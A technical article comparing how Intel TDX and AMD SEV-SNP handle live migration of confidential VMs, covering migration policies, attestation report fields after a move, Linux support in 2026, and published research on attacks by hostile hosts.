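Intel describes *MigTD* as sample code that shows the concept of a migration TD. By default it builds with what Intel calls a production policy. "Production" here refers to the root certificate and processor models in the policy, not to whether Intel considers the program ready for customers. A pre-production version uses a test certificate, and the two versions cannot work together.

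The instructions for one build format include an option called `test_disable_ra_and_accept_all`, which, judging by its name, turns off remote attestation and accepts every counterpart. This is reasonable in a test build but would be dangerous in a data centre, where a customer's only sign of it would be an unfamiliar hash. Intel provides a container for reproducible builds and a tool that calculates the hash, so an outsider can compile the published code and check whether a provider is running the same code, but only if the provider discloses which version and policy it uses.

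Intel's guide to enabling TDX covers launching, shutting down and attesting TDs on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. It mentions live migration only as an example of a feature that Intel may add to the guide as support becomes available. In Intel's list of TDX documents, the migration specifications date from June 2026, but the design guide for migration TDs was last updated in December 2023.

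### Rebinding and policies that age

A policy that was strict enough at launch becomes too lax when researchers find flaws in the versions it accepts. The list of revoked certificates, which the 2023 guide treats as part of the policy, can also go out of date. If Intel revokes the certificate of a compromised processor, a migration TD with an old list will keep accepting that processor.

The migration TD measures both the policy and the revocation list, so updating either one changes its measurement. The updated migration TD then no longer matches the hash that the host registered when it launched the customer's TD. The provider can keep the old migration TD for TDs that are already running, but this preserves the outdated rules. Alternatively, it can leave the relevant register out of the hash from the beginning, but then the customer can't verify the rules.

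Rebinding is meant to offer a better choice by letting the host replace a TD's migration TD after launch. Intel's June 2026 reference includes one function the hypervisor uses to rebind a migration TD and another a service TD uses to approve the change, so the hypervisor apparently cannot make the replacement alone. The TDX module keeps the original hash alongside the current one. *MigTD*'s instructions cover binding and pre-binding but not rebinding.

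If the TD that approves a rebinding checks too little, a host could show the customer a strict migration TD at launch and switch to a permissive one later. Intel's joint security review with Microsoft found vulnerabilities in both binding and rebinding that needed repairs.

### Moving the check into the TDX module

In a November 2025 draft, *Intel TDX Module Extension for Pre-Migration*, Intel (2025) proposes replacing the migration TD with an extension of the TDX module called MIG NRX (NRX stands for "non-root mode extension"). The June 2026 reference calls this feature the Migration Setup service and describes it as unreleased.

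Under this design, the host writes the SHA-384 hash of a migration policy into a TD's settings before it finalises the TD. Finalising makes the hash read-only, and the TD's attestation reports include it. MIG NRX does not store the policy. To migrate the TD, the host must supply the full policy, and the TDX module checks that it matches the hash. The host gets an error if the policy doesn't match or if it never set a hash.

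The remaining steps resemble those of the migration TD. The extensions on the two hosts authenticate each other with quotes, check the policies, exchange keys that the TDX modules have generated, and close the connection. The hypervisor drives the process by repeatedly calling a single function, which returns a status indicating the next step, such as sending a message to the other host, waiting for a reply or obtaining a quote. The hypervisor can abandon the process, but it cannot get the keys installed without the policy check.

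If a host updates its TDX module during this exchange and the update raises the module's SVN, MIG NRX goes back to the first step, so neither side has to rely on a quote that describes the old version.

MIG NRX becomes part of the TCB of every migratable TD. According to Intel, it is not part of the TDX module's own TCB, so a flaw in the extension should not compromise the module or the TDs that cannot migrate.

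The June 2026 reference adds a second kind of policy, the platform policy, which each host may supply. The source host must still supply the TD's own policy. The hash in the TD's settings doesn't cover platform policies. The reference doesn't define the format of either kind of policy, because the cross-reference to the definition is broken.

### How the two designs compare

| | Migration TD | MIG NRX |
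|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | Any vendor, probably the cloud provider or Intel | Intel |
| Who picks the policy | The provider, for all TDs that share the migration TD | The host, for each TD separately |
| What the customer checks | A hash of the migration TD, normally including its policy | A hash of the policy, and the TDX module's version |
| What happens when the policy ages | The provider keeps it, or rebinds to a new migration TD | The policy cannot change while the TD exists |
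| Status | Sample code | Unreleased in June 2026 |

MIG NRX makes the customer's first check easier. With a migration TD, the customer has to judge both the policy and a program that the provider may have written. MIG NRX comes from Intel, whose TDX module the customer has to trust anyway, so the customer only has to judge the policy. But providers can no longer write their own checks. MIG NRX will be able to restrict moves by a server's owner or location only if Intel's policy format supports such rules.

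The customer can't set the policy directly in either design. Under MIG NRX, the host sets the hash, but the customer can refuse to release secrets to a TD with the wrong one. Because the policy belongs to the TD rather than to the migration software, a provider could offer each customer on the same server a different policy. The provider would have to give the customer the policy text, since the customer can't work out the rules from the hash.

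The designs differ most for long-running TDs. Intel's November draft provides no way to change a policy once the TD exists, and the June reference does not appear to add one. This prevents a host from relaxing the rules after the first attestation. However, a minimum version set at launch still applies years later, even if researchers have since found flaws in it. If the policy requires exact versions instead, the TD can no longer move once the provider has updated the other hosts. To fix either problem, the provider has to shut the TD down and launch a new one with a new policy, and the customer has to attest it and release the secrets again.

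Platform policies may lessen this problem. If a move has to satisfy the TD's policy and both platform policies, a provider could add newer minimums without changing the hash, though the customer would have to trust that the provider had done so.

A policy could instead require only that the destination's firmware be at least as new as the source's. This rule never needs new version numbers, and it stops a host from sending a TD to a platform with older firmware. But it doesn't make the provider install updates, so a TD could move indefinitely among hosts that all have the same known flaw.

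## How AMD SEV-SNP migration is designed and how far it has been built

AMD's design for moving an SEV-SNP VM relies on a second protected VM, the migration agent, which receives the moving VM's internal state and the key to its exported memory. AMD specifies how the agent communicates with the firmware but leaves most security decisions to whoever writes the agent. As of June 2026, Linux could not migrate SEV-SNP VMs, with or without an agent.

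### The older scheme and its slow processor

AMD's original SEV, introduced in 2016, encrypts a VM's memory, and its SEV-ES extension also encrypts the VM's registers. Under both, the AMD Secure Processor carried out migration itself. The Secure Processors on the two hosts derived transport keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method of agreeing on a secret over an open channel. The destination used its chip endorsement key (CEK), a signing key unique to each processor, to prove that it was a genuine AMD platform. The Secure Processors then re-encrypted the VM's memory at each end. Customers did not have to trust any additional software, because AMD's firmware was already in the TCB.

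Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik rejected this method because every page had to pass through the Secure Processor's small ARM core, which could not copy a VM's memory fast enough. The core's speed would replace B, the rate at which the hosts can send memory, in the earlier calculation of migration times. If it could re-encrypt a hypothetical 200 MB/s, the first round for a VM with 64 GB would take over five minutes, and the amount left to copy would never shrink if the VM changed its memory faster than that.

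### How an extracted chip key defeats the older scheme

The source verified the destination only by the destination's chip key, so anyone who extracted such a key could impersonate a genuine AMD processor. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) showed how to extract one with cheap equipment.

The Secure Processor first runs a small program in read-only memory, which AMD cannot update. This program loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, checks it against a built-in hash, then uses it to verify the rest of the firmware. The researchers put their own key on the flash chip and connected a microcontroller to the bus that sets the processor's voltage. By briefly lowering the voltage during the hash comparison, they could make the Secure Processor accept their key and run their code. If an attempt failed, they could reset the server and try again about three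 seconds later. The microcontroller cost about $30 and a flash programmer about $12. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD server processor that then supported SEV, and the researchers published signatures made with extracted keys as proof.

An attacker can use a key extracted from one processor to read the memory of VMs on other servers, without physical access to those servers. Suppose a dishonest cloud administrator has such a key and can order migrations. The administrator migrates a customer's VM to a fake destination that signs with the key. The source's Secure Processor accepts the signature and agrees on transport keys with the fake destination, which can then decrypt the VM's memory.

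The fake destination's key must come from a processor of the same generation as the source's. The source may also require a signature from the provider's own certificate authority, but Buhren and Krachenfels point out that administrators need the same signature whenever they add a server. Nobody can revoke a CEK, and firmware updates do not change it, so an extracted key stays valid.

### What versioned keys fixed

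SEV-SNP introduced the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), a signing key that changes with the firmware version. If an attacker steals a VCEK through a firmware bug, AMD can fix the bug and raise the version number, which gives the chip a different VCEK. A relying party that requires the new version will reject signatures made with the stolen key.

Requiring a newer version does not help if the attacker has the secrets from which the chip derives its VCEKs, since the attacker can then sign as that version too. Buhren and Krachenfels extracted these secrets from a Milan processor. Their experiments do not cover AMD's later generations.

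Under SEV-SNP, the Secure Processors no longer negotiate migrations with each other, so an attacker using a forged identity has to deceive whoever decides which migration agent to trust. In the researchers' scenario, the attacker forges an attestation report so that a customer accepts a malicious agent, which can then decrypt the VM's memory.

### Binding an agent at launch

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes the current design. Each VM can have only one migration agent, but an agent can serve many VMs. The hypervisor specifies the agent when it begins launching the VM, and the firmware accepts it only if the VM's policy allows one. The customer sets this policy, which cannot change during the VM's lifetime. A migration agent can't have its own agent, so a provider cannot move it this way and will normally run one on every host.

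AMD counts the agent as part of the VM's TCB. The VM's attestation report identifies the agent only by a random number, so the customer also has to check the agent's own report to learn what software it runs.

The firmware first generates a random secret called the VM root key (VMRK), which the agent can replace with another until the launch is complete. A VM can have the firmware derive keys, for example to encrypt data stored outside the VM's protected memory. If the firmware derives a key from the VCEK, the VM cannot obtain the same key on another machine, so it loses access to the data when it moves. Deriving the key from the VMRK avoids this because the VMRK moves with the VM.

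The offline encryption key (OEK), not the VMRK, encrypts the VM's memory during a migration. The firmware generates the OEK when the launch begins.

### Moving the VM through its agent

A migration through the agent has four stages:

1. The source hypervisor has the firmware swap out every page of the VM's memory. The firmware decrypts each page and encrypts it again under the OEK. The VM's saved registers are in pages of their own, which the firmware exports in the same way.
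2. The hypervisor asks the agent to export the VM's context. This is a record of about 700 bytes that includes the launch measurement, the policy, the OEK, the VMRK and the keys that the VM uses to communicate with the firmware. The firmware sends it to the agent over an encrypted channel and stops the VM from running on the source.
3. The agent sends the context to an agent on the destination host, while the hypervisors transfer the encrypted pages.
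4. The destination hypervisor creates an empty context with a new memory key, and the agent there has the firmware fill it with the imported one. The hypervisor then has the firmware swap in the pages, and the VM resumes.

The firmware must also prevent the host from delivering an old copy of a page. For each page it swaps out, it creates a 64-byte metadata entry containing the page's address, permissions and an authentication tag. The tag serves the same purpose as the MACs in TDX. Each metadata page holds 64 entries, and the firmware encrypts and swaps out these pages too. Each metadata page needs its own entry, so the entries form a tree.

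A VM with 64 GB of memory has 16,777,216 pages of 4 KB. Their entries fill at least 262,144 metadata pages. The entries for those metadata pages fill 4,096 more, and the next two levels take 64 pages and one page. The firmware stores the entry for that last page in the VM's context. The agent therefore carries a single entry that authenticates the whole tree, and the tree adds only about 1 GB to the transfer.

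When the destination hypervisor returns a page, the firmware compares its tag with the one in the tree. An old copy has a different tag, and the host cannot substitute an old metadata entry because it would no longer match the level above. The firmware also marks each entry as used, so the host cannot swap in the same page twice.

This protects memory well but is a poor fit for live migration. The VM cannot use a page after the hypervisor has swapped it out, and in AMD's design the agent exports the context only after all the memory has been transferred. The VM is therefore unusable for most of the transfer, as in the cold migration that Intel describes.

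### What AMD leaves to the agent's author

AMD's specification does not cover the transfer between migration agents or how they secure it. An agent's developer has to decide how it verifies that the other agent is genuine, how it encrypts the connection and which destinations it accepts. An agent could require recent firmware on the destination, restrict moves to servers the provider has registered, or require the customer's approval for each move. It could also send VMs anywhere, because AMD defines no policy format or minimum requirements. Intel also leaves much of the policy to providers, but it has published a design guide and sample code for its migration TD.

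A migration agent would probably identify its counterpart by an attestation report, the standard evidence in SEV-SNP. It would then be vulnerable to an attacker who forges the report with secrets extracted from a Milan processor. The agent could refuse to send VMs to Milan processors or accept only chips that the provider has registered, but its author would have to add these checks.

The agent also has more power than Intel's migration TD. A migration TD handles the session keys, while the TDX modules protect the VM's state and check it on arrival. AMD's agent receives the context in readable form. AMD warns hypervisor developers that they must trust the agent not to alter a flag that stops the VM from using the chip's own key. The context also contains the launch measurement and the policy, and the checks AMD lists for an import would not detect a change to either. A malicious agent could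 apparently make a VM report a false launch measurement or let the host debug the VM.

The agent is also partly responsible for preventing duplicates. The firmware stops the source VM during the export, but none of the import checks would detect that another host had already imported the same context, so a faulty agent could start two copies by sending it to two destinations. The specification has no equivalent of Intel's abort token. If a transfer fails, the agent would presumably have to import the context on the source again, after somehow making sure that the destination had not used it.

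### Letting the VM help

AMD also specifies guest-assisted migration, which is meant to move memory faster. The initial migration image (IMI), which is part of the VM's own software, copies the memory. The firmware measures the IMI separately when it launches the VM.

To move the VM, the destination hypervisor launches a new VM that contains only the IMI. The source's agent exports the context, but this time the firmware lets the VM keep running so that it can send its own memory. The destination's agent then calls the firmware to replace the new VM's context with the exported one. The firmware first checks that the new VM's IMI has the same measurement as the original VM's, which stops a host from substituting different migration software.

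To gain this speed, the design moves two jobs from the firmware to the IMI. The exported context no longer contains the root of the metadata tree, so the IMI must detect missing and outdated pages. The firmware also leaves the source VM able to run, and AMD expects the IMI to shut it down at the end. If the IMI doesn't shut it down, both copies can run. TDX does not rely on software inside the VM for either job.

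The specification is inconsistent about VMs that have no agent. Its overview states that such a VM cannot be exported and has to shut down to move. But later chapters let such a VM export its own context, and define a message that an IMI on the destination can use to take it over. Only software at the VM's highest privilege level may request the export. This mode suits the designs that Linux developers have proposed, which put the migration software inside the VM's own protection.

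### Migration helpers in the Linux proposals

Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik proposed adding a migration handler to OVMF, the open-source firmware that many VMs use to start up. The handler's two main functions are exporting and importing pages, which it encrypts under a transport key shared with its counterpart. It runs on the server's main cores, which avoids the bottleneck of the Secure Processor. It also works if the VM's operating system has crashed or is still starting.

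The handler needs a virtual processor to run on while the VM keeps running. One option is to give the VM an extra virtual processor and hide it from the operating system. The other is a mirror VM, a second VM that shares the first one's memory and encryption key. The Secure Processor treats the two as the same VM, so the mirror can read the memory it has to send.

In this proposal, the customer checks the launch measurements of both the source and the destination, and supplies the transport key only if both are acceptable. This gives the customer control over every move, which neither Intel's design nor AMD's migration agent guarantees. However, the provider can't empty a server at short notice unless the customer runs a service that checks the measurements and supplies the key automatically.

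The handler was originally designed for SEV and SEV-ES, which do not protect memory against replay. SEV-SNP does, and Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik did not resolve how the handler could stop a host from dropping pages or sending old ones. Restoring the registers was also difficult, because under SEV-ES the destination handler would have to set each one individually before the operating system could continue.

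AMD's Linux developers have since planned to use a secure VM service module (SVSM) for migration. SEV-SNP divides a VM into four privilege levels, numbered from 0 (most privileged) to 3. An SVSM is a small program that runs at level 0 and provides services to an operating system at a less privileged level. AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) defines the interface between the two. In *Supporting Live Migration of Confidential VMs in KVM*, Gupta and Lendacky (2023) proposed that an SVSM or a similar service inside the VM should carry out SEV-SNP migration. They also wanted a common Linux interface that would work for TDX.

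In a 2024 talk, *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd & mirror VM*, Gupta compared two ways of running the SVSM during a migration. The first uses a mirror VM, which the host creates when the migration begins. Each of the mirror's virtual processors is a QEMU migration thread, and the host can add more to speed up copying. A separate VM also makes it easier for a cloud provider to account for the processor time migration uses.

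The obstacle is guest_memfd, the part of Linux that manages the private memory of confidential VMs. In 2024 it tied each region of memory to a single VM, so a mirror VM could not share it. Gupta's alternative was to add "shadow" virtual processors to the original VM and run the SVSM on those. This avoids sharing memory between VMs, but KVM would need to give the shadow processors identifiers that do not clash with those of the ordinary ones. The code to run QEMU's migration threads on shadow processors existed, but KVM did not support the separate identifiers.

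Both options still lacked large parts of a working migration. The missing parts Gupta listed were a way to attest the destination, a way to protect the integrity of memory in transit, and new guest_memfd functions for copying memory before and after the switch.

AMD's plans also differ on what tracks the pages that change during the copy. It is the host in Gupta's slides and the mirror VM in Lendacky and Gupta's abstract for the same talk (2024). A hostile host could keep a false record, as it could under TDX if the module did not keep its own. If the host does the tracking under SEV-SNP, the SVSM will therefore need another way to detect stale pages. Gupta's list of remaining work includes a validation step at the end of the migration, which might serve this purpose.

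### What each design adds to the TCB

| Design | Extra software to trust | What it can access | How the customer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older SEV scheme | None beyond AMD's firmware | Every VM on the host | The platform's chip key |
| Migration agent | A separate VM | The state and memory of every VM it serves | The agent's own attestation report |
| Handler in OVMF | Migration code in the VM's firmware | One VM's memory | The VM's launch measurement |
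| SVSM | The SVSM, including its migration code | One VM's memory | The VM's launch measurement |

The choice between a mirror VM and an extra virtual processor makes little difference to the TCB, since both run the same code with the same access. It mainly affects how much of KVM and guest_memfd the developers have to change.

An in-VM helper has two security advantages over an agent. The customer can check it as part of the VM's launch measurement, without obtaining a second report, and a compromised helper exposes only one VM rather than every VM an agent serves. These advantages are weaker if every VM runs the same faulty helper, because an attacker could exploit the same bug in each of them.

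The helper's disadvantage is that the customer's VM must contain it from the start. A provider can't add it later without changing the launch measurement, and updating it normally means relaunching the VM. Customers who build their own VM images would have to include software that their provider's migration system supports. An SVSM adds the least code to trust for customers who already run one for other services, because only the migration code is new. Other customers have to trust an additional program with more privilege than the operating system.

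The provider also has to rely on code that the customer controls. As Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik note, QEMU cannot verify that the handler is running properly. A customer could disable it, deliberately or by mistake, and so prevent the provider from emptying a server.

### What Linux supports in 2026

KVM gained basic support for SEV-SNP VMs in Linux 6.11. The code described in Bonzini's merge message for that support (2024) launches and measures a VM, starts its additional virtual processors and handles changes to its memory pages, but does not migrate the VM.

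For the older SEV and SEV-ES, KVM supports a simpler kind of migration, which moves a VM from one process to another on the same server. Gonda's *Add AMD SEV and SEV-ES intra host migration support* (2021) presents this as a low-overhead way to upgrade the program that manages the VM, such as QEMU, without moving the VM to a new host. The VM stays on the same processor, so nobody has to re-encrypt its memory or authenticate another platform.

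Even handover and mirroring do not work properly for SEV-SNP VMs. On 2 June 2026, Patra (2026) proposed a patch to make KVM refuse both operations. KVM's existing checks let such requests through, although the code to complete them was missing. A handover neither transferred nor set up the lock and the two buffers that KVM uses to pass messages between the VM and the firmware. Mirroring did not copy some of the VM's settings, so KVM would treat the mirror as an older SEV VM while its encryption key occupied a slot reserved for SEV-SNP. Patra traced both problems to KVM's first SEV-SNP code and added tests that check that KVM rejects both operations until someone writes the missing parts.

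Lendacky reviewed the patch for AMD. Xu (2026), replying to the *KVM* patches in July, accepted two unrelated fixes from the same series into the kernel's cryptography code. The patch that blocks handovers belongs to KVM, as do its tests, and it is unclear whether KVM's maintainers have merged them. Merging the patch would make little practical difference to providers, because without it KVM may attempt a handover that it cannot complete correctly instead of returning an error.

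The patch also shows that the mirror VM proposal is far from working. Running a migration helper in a mirror VM requires KVM to mirror an SEV-SNP VM, which is one of the two operations Patra wants to block.

Recent AMD firmware does not support SEV-ES VMs on a host where SEV-SNP is enabled, so a provider with such firmware cannot run the older SEV-ES VMs alongside SEV-SNP ones to keep some VMs easier to migrate. Because of this restriction, Christopherson accepted changes in May 2026 that stop KVM from offering VM types the firmware has disabled.

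A provider that writes its own hypervisor could use AMD's migration functions without waiting for Linux to support them. It can query the firmware for which export and import messages the installed version supports. It would still have to write the migration agent, including everything that AMD leaves unspecified.

Some maintenance does not require migration, because AMD lets a hypervisor replace the SEV-SNP firmware while VMs keep running. Each firmware image specifies the oldest version that can be updated this way. If the host's firmware is older than that, the provider has to shut down all the SEV-SNP VMs on the host before updating it. A provider that uses standard Linux also has to shut them down before rebooting the host or replacing its hardware.

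## What an attestation report shows after a move

After a move, a fresh attestation report describes the destination's processor and firmware. It does not list the hosts the VM has used, and it may not show that the VM has moved. Its migration fields are most useful before the relying party releases a secret, because they show whether the host may move the VM and what will check the destinations.

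### Migration fields in a TDX report

The host sets an attribute bit called MIGRATABLE when it creates a TD that it may later want to move. The TD keeps its attributes when it moves, and every report includes them. In an April draft of the TDX module's interface specification, Intel (2026) says the bit has a negative effect on security but, unlike debugging, does not make the TD untrustworthy. A relying party that wants its TD to stay on one host therefore needs its own rule to reject reports in which the bit is set.

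The SERVTD_HASH field holds the hash that identifies the migration TD and normally its policy. According to the May edition of Intel's base specification for the module (2026), the module on the destination recalculates this hash after a move. If both hosts run the same migration TD with the same policy, the value should stay the same, so an unchanged hash is no evidence that the TD has stayed where it was. A changed hash is a sign that something has happened to the TD.

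The report also contains two version numbers for the TDX module. TEE_TCB_SVN belongs to the module that created the TD on its current platform, and TEE_TCB_SVN2 to the module running now, which may be newer if the host has updated it in place. For a TD that has moved, "created" refers to the moment when the destination host made the empty template. Both numbers therefore describe the destination:

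| Field | Subject | After a move |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | The TD's initial contents | Unchanged |
| Run-time registers | Software measured since launch | Unchanged by the move itself |
| Attributes, including MIGRATABLE | The TD's settings | Unchanged |
| CPUSVN | The processor's microcode and other low-level components | The destination's |
| TEE_TCB_SVN | The TDX module when the TD was created on this platform | The destination's |
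| TEE_TCB_SVN2 | The TDX module now | The destination's |
| SERVTD_HASH | The migration TD | Recalculated, often to the same value |

Someone who first encounters a TD after a move cannot tell from these fields where it started. This matters because a flaw on the original host might have let the operator read or alter the TD's memory. Moving the TD to an up-to-date host would not undo the damage, but the new report would show no sign of the flaw.

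### Recording where a TD started

Intel has designed an extended structure that preserves some of this history. If the host sets an attribute called SERVTD_EXT, the report contains a SHA-384 hash of the structure in place of SERVTD_HASH. Intel's *TD Migration Application Binary Interface (ABI) Reference* (2026) defines its main fields:

- INIT_CPUSVN and INIT_TEE_TCB_SVN hold the versions of the processor's low-level components and the TDX module when the host initialised the TD.
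- INIT_TEE_MODEL identifies the original processor model, because version numbers from different models are not comparable.
- INIT_INFO_HASH identifies the migration TD bound at launch.
- CUR_INFO_HASH identifies the one bound now.

The last two fields let a relying party notice if the host has rebound the TD to a different migration TD. When the host uses a policy hash instead of a migration TD, both fields contain the policy hash.

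The report contains a 48-byte hash of the structure but not the structure itself. The quoting enclave signs the report's body, including this hash. The relying party has to get the individual values elsewhere, perhaps from the host, but it can detect false ones by hashing the values and comparing the result with the signed hash. A relying party that kept the TD's first report can fill in most of the original values itself.

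Support for SERVTD_EXT depends on the version of the TDX module. A relying party can tell from the attributes in the same quote which kind of hash it has received. If the bit is zero, the quote contains the ordinary SERVTD_HASH and no record of the original versions.

Even the extended structure omits the hosts in between. Suppose a TD starts on host A, spends a month on host B and then moves to host C. The structure contains A's versions and the ordinary fields contain C's, but B's appear nowhere. Intel has reserved space for a hash of an audit log, which might eventually fill this gap, but the TDX module currently sets it to zero.

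### Migration fields in an SEV-SNP report

On AMD's platform, the attestation report includes the customer's policy, which has a bit that permits a migration agent. If the bit is zero, the host cannot bind an agent, so it cannot move the VM without help from software inside the VM.

If the VM has an agent, the VM's report includes the agent's report ID, a random number that identifies the agent. Each host has its own agent, so this ID changes with every move, even if all the agents run the same software. The relying party then has to check the new agent too.

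Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, modelled what happens to the other fields. In their model, the destination's firmware gives an imported VM a fresh report ID, and the VM's launch version becomes that of the destination:

| Field | After a move |
|---|---|
| Launch measurement and policy | Unchanged, if the agents are honest |
| VM's report ID | New |
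| Agent's report ID | That of the destination's agent |
| Chip identifier | The destination's, unless the provider's signing key hides it |
| Launch version | The destination's |
| Current version | The destination's |
| Committed version, the minimum for rollback | The destination's |
| Reported version, used for the signing key | The destination's |

If real firmware matches the model, a relying party that keeps earlier reports can detect moves by comparing them with later ones. When a VM leaves a host and later returns, its chip identifier is unchanged but its report ID is different. This would show that the VM had been away, but not where it had been. A single report doesn't allow this comparison, and none of the four version numbers preserves the original host's value.

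### A formal search for weaknesses

Paradžik and colleagues investigated whether a hostile host could misuse SEV-SNP's commands to reach a state that AMD never intended. They modelled the VM, its owner, the migration agent and the firmware as interacting state machines, and used Tamarin, an automated prover, to test whether particular security properties always hold. Tamarin searches for a sequence of events that violates a property. Any such sequence is an attack, and if the search finishes without finding one, the property holds in the model.

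The attacker in the model controls the hypervisor and the network. They can start any number of VMs, issue commands in any order and steal many of the keys, but they cannot break the encryption. The model covers launch, attestation, key derivation, page swapping and migration through an agent. It limits each VM to two migrations and assumes agents on different hosts already have a secure channel. It leaves out firmware updates, guest-assisted migration and the signing keys that AMD issues to providers.

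The researchers checked 114 properties, of which 42 concerned security and most of the rest were intermediate steps in the proofs. All the secrecy and freshness properties held. Five security properties failed, all for VMs whose policy permits migration, while the corresponding properties held for VMs whose policy forbids it.

All five failures have the same cause. A VM communicates with the firmware through messages encrypted under a key that the firmware places in its memory at launch. The key moves with the VM, and nothing in a message ties it to a particular platform. A hostile host can exploit this as follows:

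1. The VM requests an attestation report while running on host A.
2. The hypervisor holds the request back and has the VM moved to host B.
3. The hypervisor on host B delivers the old request, and B's firmware accepts it and issues a report describing B.
4. The relying party verifies the report and concludes that the VM was on B when it made the request.

The same trick works with requests for derived keys. It also works in the other direction, when a VM accepts a reply from the firmware on its previous host. These combinations account for four of the failures. In the fifth, the relying party draws a false conclusion about where the VM made its request.

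This gap can expose secrets even though the VM is on host B when the firmware issues the report. In the usual exchange, the VM creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in its request. If it created the key pair on host A, and A has a flaw that exposes memory, an attacker may already have the private key. The report describes host B, which is up to date, so the relying party encrypts its secret to a key that the attacker holds.

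The attack does not forge a report. Paradžik and colleagues proved a weaker property, that if the attacker hasn't stolen the relevant keys, every report the owner verifies answers a genuine request from a VM on some platform. They considered giving the VM a new message key after each move, which would prevent the attack in the model. But the firmware would have to change the VM's memory during the import, and they could not see how to do that without restarting the VM.

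TDX is less exposed to this trick. A TD obtains its local report directly from the TDX module, and the processor authenticates it with a key that other processors do not have. If the TD moves before the quoting enclave signs the report, verification fails. Intel recommends that the TD then produce a new report and try again, perhaps three to five times. A hostile host can exploit the retry by moving the TD to a better host after the first request, so that the second attempt succeeds there. However, the TD creates the second report on the host that the quote describes, and it can treat the earlier failure as a hint that it may have moved.

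### Moving a VM just for its check

A malicious provider can also deceive the relying party without tampering with any messages. The provider runs the VM on a host with vulnerable firmware and moves it to an up-to-date host whenever it needs a report, which Paradžik and colleagues call a back-and-forth migration attack. Each report is accurate, but the VM spends most of its time on the vulnerable host. Tying messages to a platform would not prevent this, because the VM does request the report from the up-to-date host.

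The migration agents could stop the attack by refusing certain moves. When the researchers required both hosts to have the same firmware version, the attack disappeared from the model. They required equal versions for simplicity, but in practice the agents would only need to refuse moves to a lower version. The provider could then move the VM to the host with the higher version but could not move it back.

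The model also shows that the VM's security depends heavily on the channel between agents, which AMD leaves to the agent's author. In a variant of the model where a host could replay old messages on that channel, the attacker could recover the key that the VM uses to communicate with the firmware. Anyone with that key could impersonate the VM when requesting reports.

Paradžik and colleagues did not try these attacks on real hardware, and they do not claim that the attacks directly affect deployed systems. No open-source hypervisor could migrate SEV-SNP VMs at the time, and Linux still could not in June 2026, so the findings matter mainly to providers with their own hypervisors and to anyone designing a migration agent.

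The researchers reported their findings to AMD and proposed that its specification state which migration policy an agent must enforce. They also proposed that it warn readers that, once a VM is allowed to migrate, the chip identifier and committed version in its report depend on the agent's behaviour and may not describe the host on which the VM requested the report. They further suggested that reports include the set of platforms on which a VM may run. A relying party could then see in advance whether the set included a vulnerable host, although it still could not detect a move this way.

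AMD had not adopted the first proposal by January 2025, when its revised specification still left the policy to the agent's author. AMD does not appear to have added the set of permitted platforms to its reports either. TDX comes closer to doing this, because SERVTD_HASH normally covers the migration policy.

### A timeline of one TD

The old report, a fresh report and the migration policy can lead to different conclusions. In a hypothetical example, a TD starts on host A, whose TDX module has an SVN of 5. The TD's migration policy, which the migration TDs enforce, accepts any host whose module has an SVN of at least 3. The other platform versions are the same throughout. Intel later discloses a flaw that affects TDX modules with an SVN of 4 or lower and could expose a TD's memory.

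| Date and event | Old report | Fresh report | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 10:00: the relying party checks the TD on host A | SVN 5 | This is the fresh report | The TD may move to hosts with SVN 3 or above |
| 1 March, 10:05: the relying party releases a key | SVN 5, five minutes old | SVN 5 | The key may later be on a host with SVN 3 |
| 1 June: the provider moves the TD to host B | SVN 5, now wrong | SVN 4 in both fields | The move is allowed |
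| 1 September: Intel discloses the flaw | SVN 5, apparently unaffected | SVN 4, now known to be vulnerable | SVN 3 and 4 are still allowed |
| 8 September: the provider updates host B in place | SVN 5, right again by coincidence | SVN 4 at creation, 5 now | No change |
| 15 September: the provider moves the TD to host C | SVN 5 | SVN 5 in both fields | No change |

The move on 1 June breaks no rule, and the relying party might well have accepted host B if it had checked that day. The disclosure on 1 September doesn't change the fresh report, but it does change the list of secure versions against which the relying party compares it. Rechecking the stored report against the new list would be falsely reassuring, because that report still describes host A.

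The relying party can find direct evidence of the problem only until 15 September. Between the update and the next move, the two version fields differ, which shows that the TD was on host B while B ran the vulnerable module. Once the TD reaches host C, a fresh report no longer shows that it was ever on B. The extended structure doesn't show this either, because it preserves only host A's version.

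The policy is a better guide to the risk than the report. On 1 March, the relying party could see that the TD might move to a host with an SVN of 3. On 1 September, it can conclude without contacting the TD that the key may have been exposed. This conclusion is cautious, since the TD might never have left host A, but a report from host A would not rule out that it had run on host B. If the policy had required an SVN of 5, no permitted destination would have had the flaw. A relying party should therefore judge a migratable TD by the weakest host its policy allows, rather than by the SVN in its latest report.

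With SEV-SNP, the same sequence of moves would produce a similar series of old and fresh version numbers. But the relying party would have no standard policy to consult, so it would need to know which destinations the agent's software accepts.

### What could prompt a new check

A TD takes no part in its own migration, but it may be able to detect indirectly that it has moved. Some TDX modules can derive a sealing key, which a TD uses to encrypt data that only a suitable TD on the same platform can decrypt. Intel warns that a TD will get a different key after it migrates. In principle, customers could detect a move by having the TD repeat the same key request from time to time and contact the relying party if the result changes. The request goes to the TDX module rather than the hypervisor, so a host would have difficulty preparing for a test at an unpredictable time. The test would miss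 a move if the TD returned to its original host before the next request.

This would work less well on SEV-SNP. A VM can request a key that depends on the chip, but the request passes through the hypervisor. A hostile hypervisor could delay the request until the VM returned to its original host, much as in the attacks Paradžik and colleagues found.

The provider could also announce each move, perhaps by notifying the customer's verification service before the TD arrives. This would take little effort and would catch honest mistakes, such as moving a TD to a server that the customer does not accept. But a hostile host can omit the notice, so the customer cannot treat the lack of one as evidence that the TD has not moved.

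Timed checks do not depend on the host's honesty in the same way, because the relying party sends a new random number at intervals and stops trusting the TD if it gets no acceptable answer. With hourly checks, a TD that moves to an unacceptable host and stays there can go unnoticed for up to an hour, or half an hour on average if moves happen at random times. More frequent checks shorten this period but require more quotes and verification.

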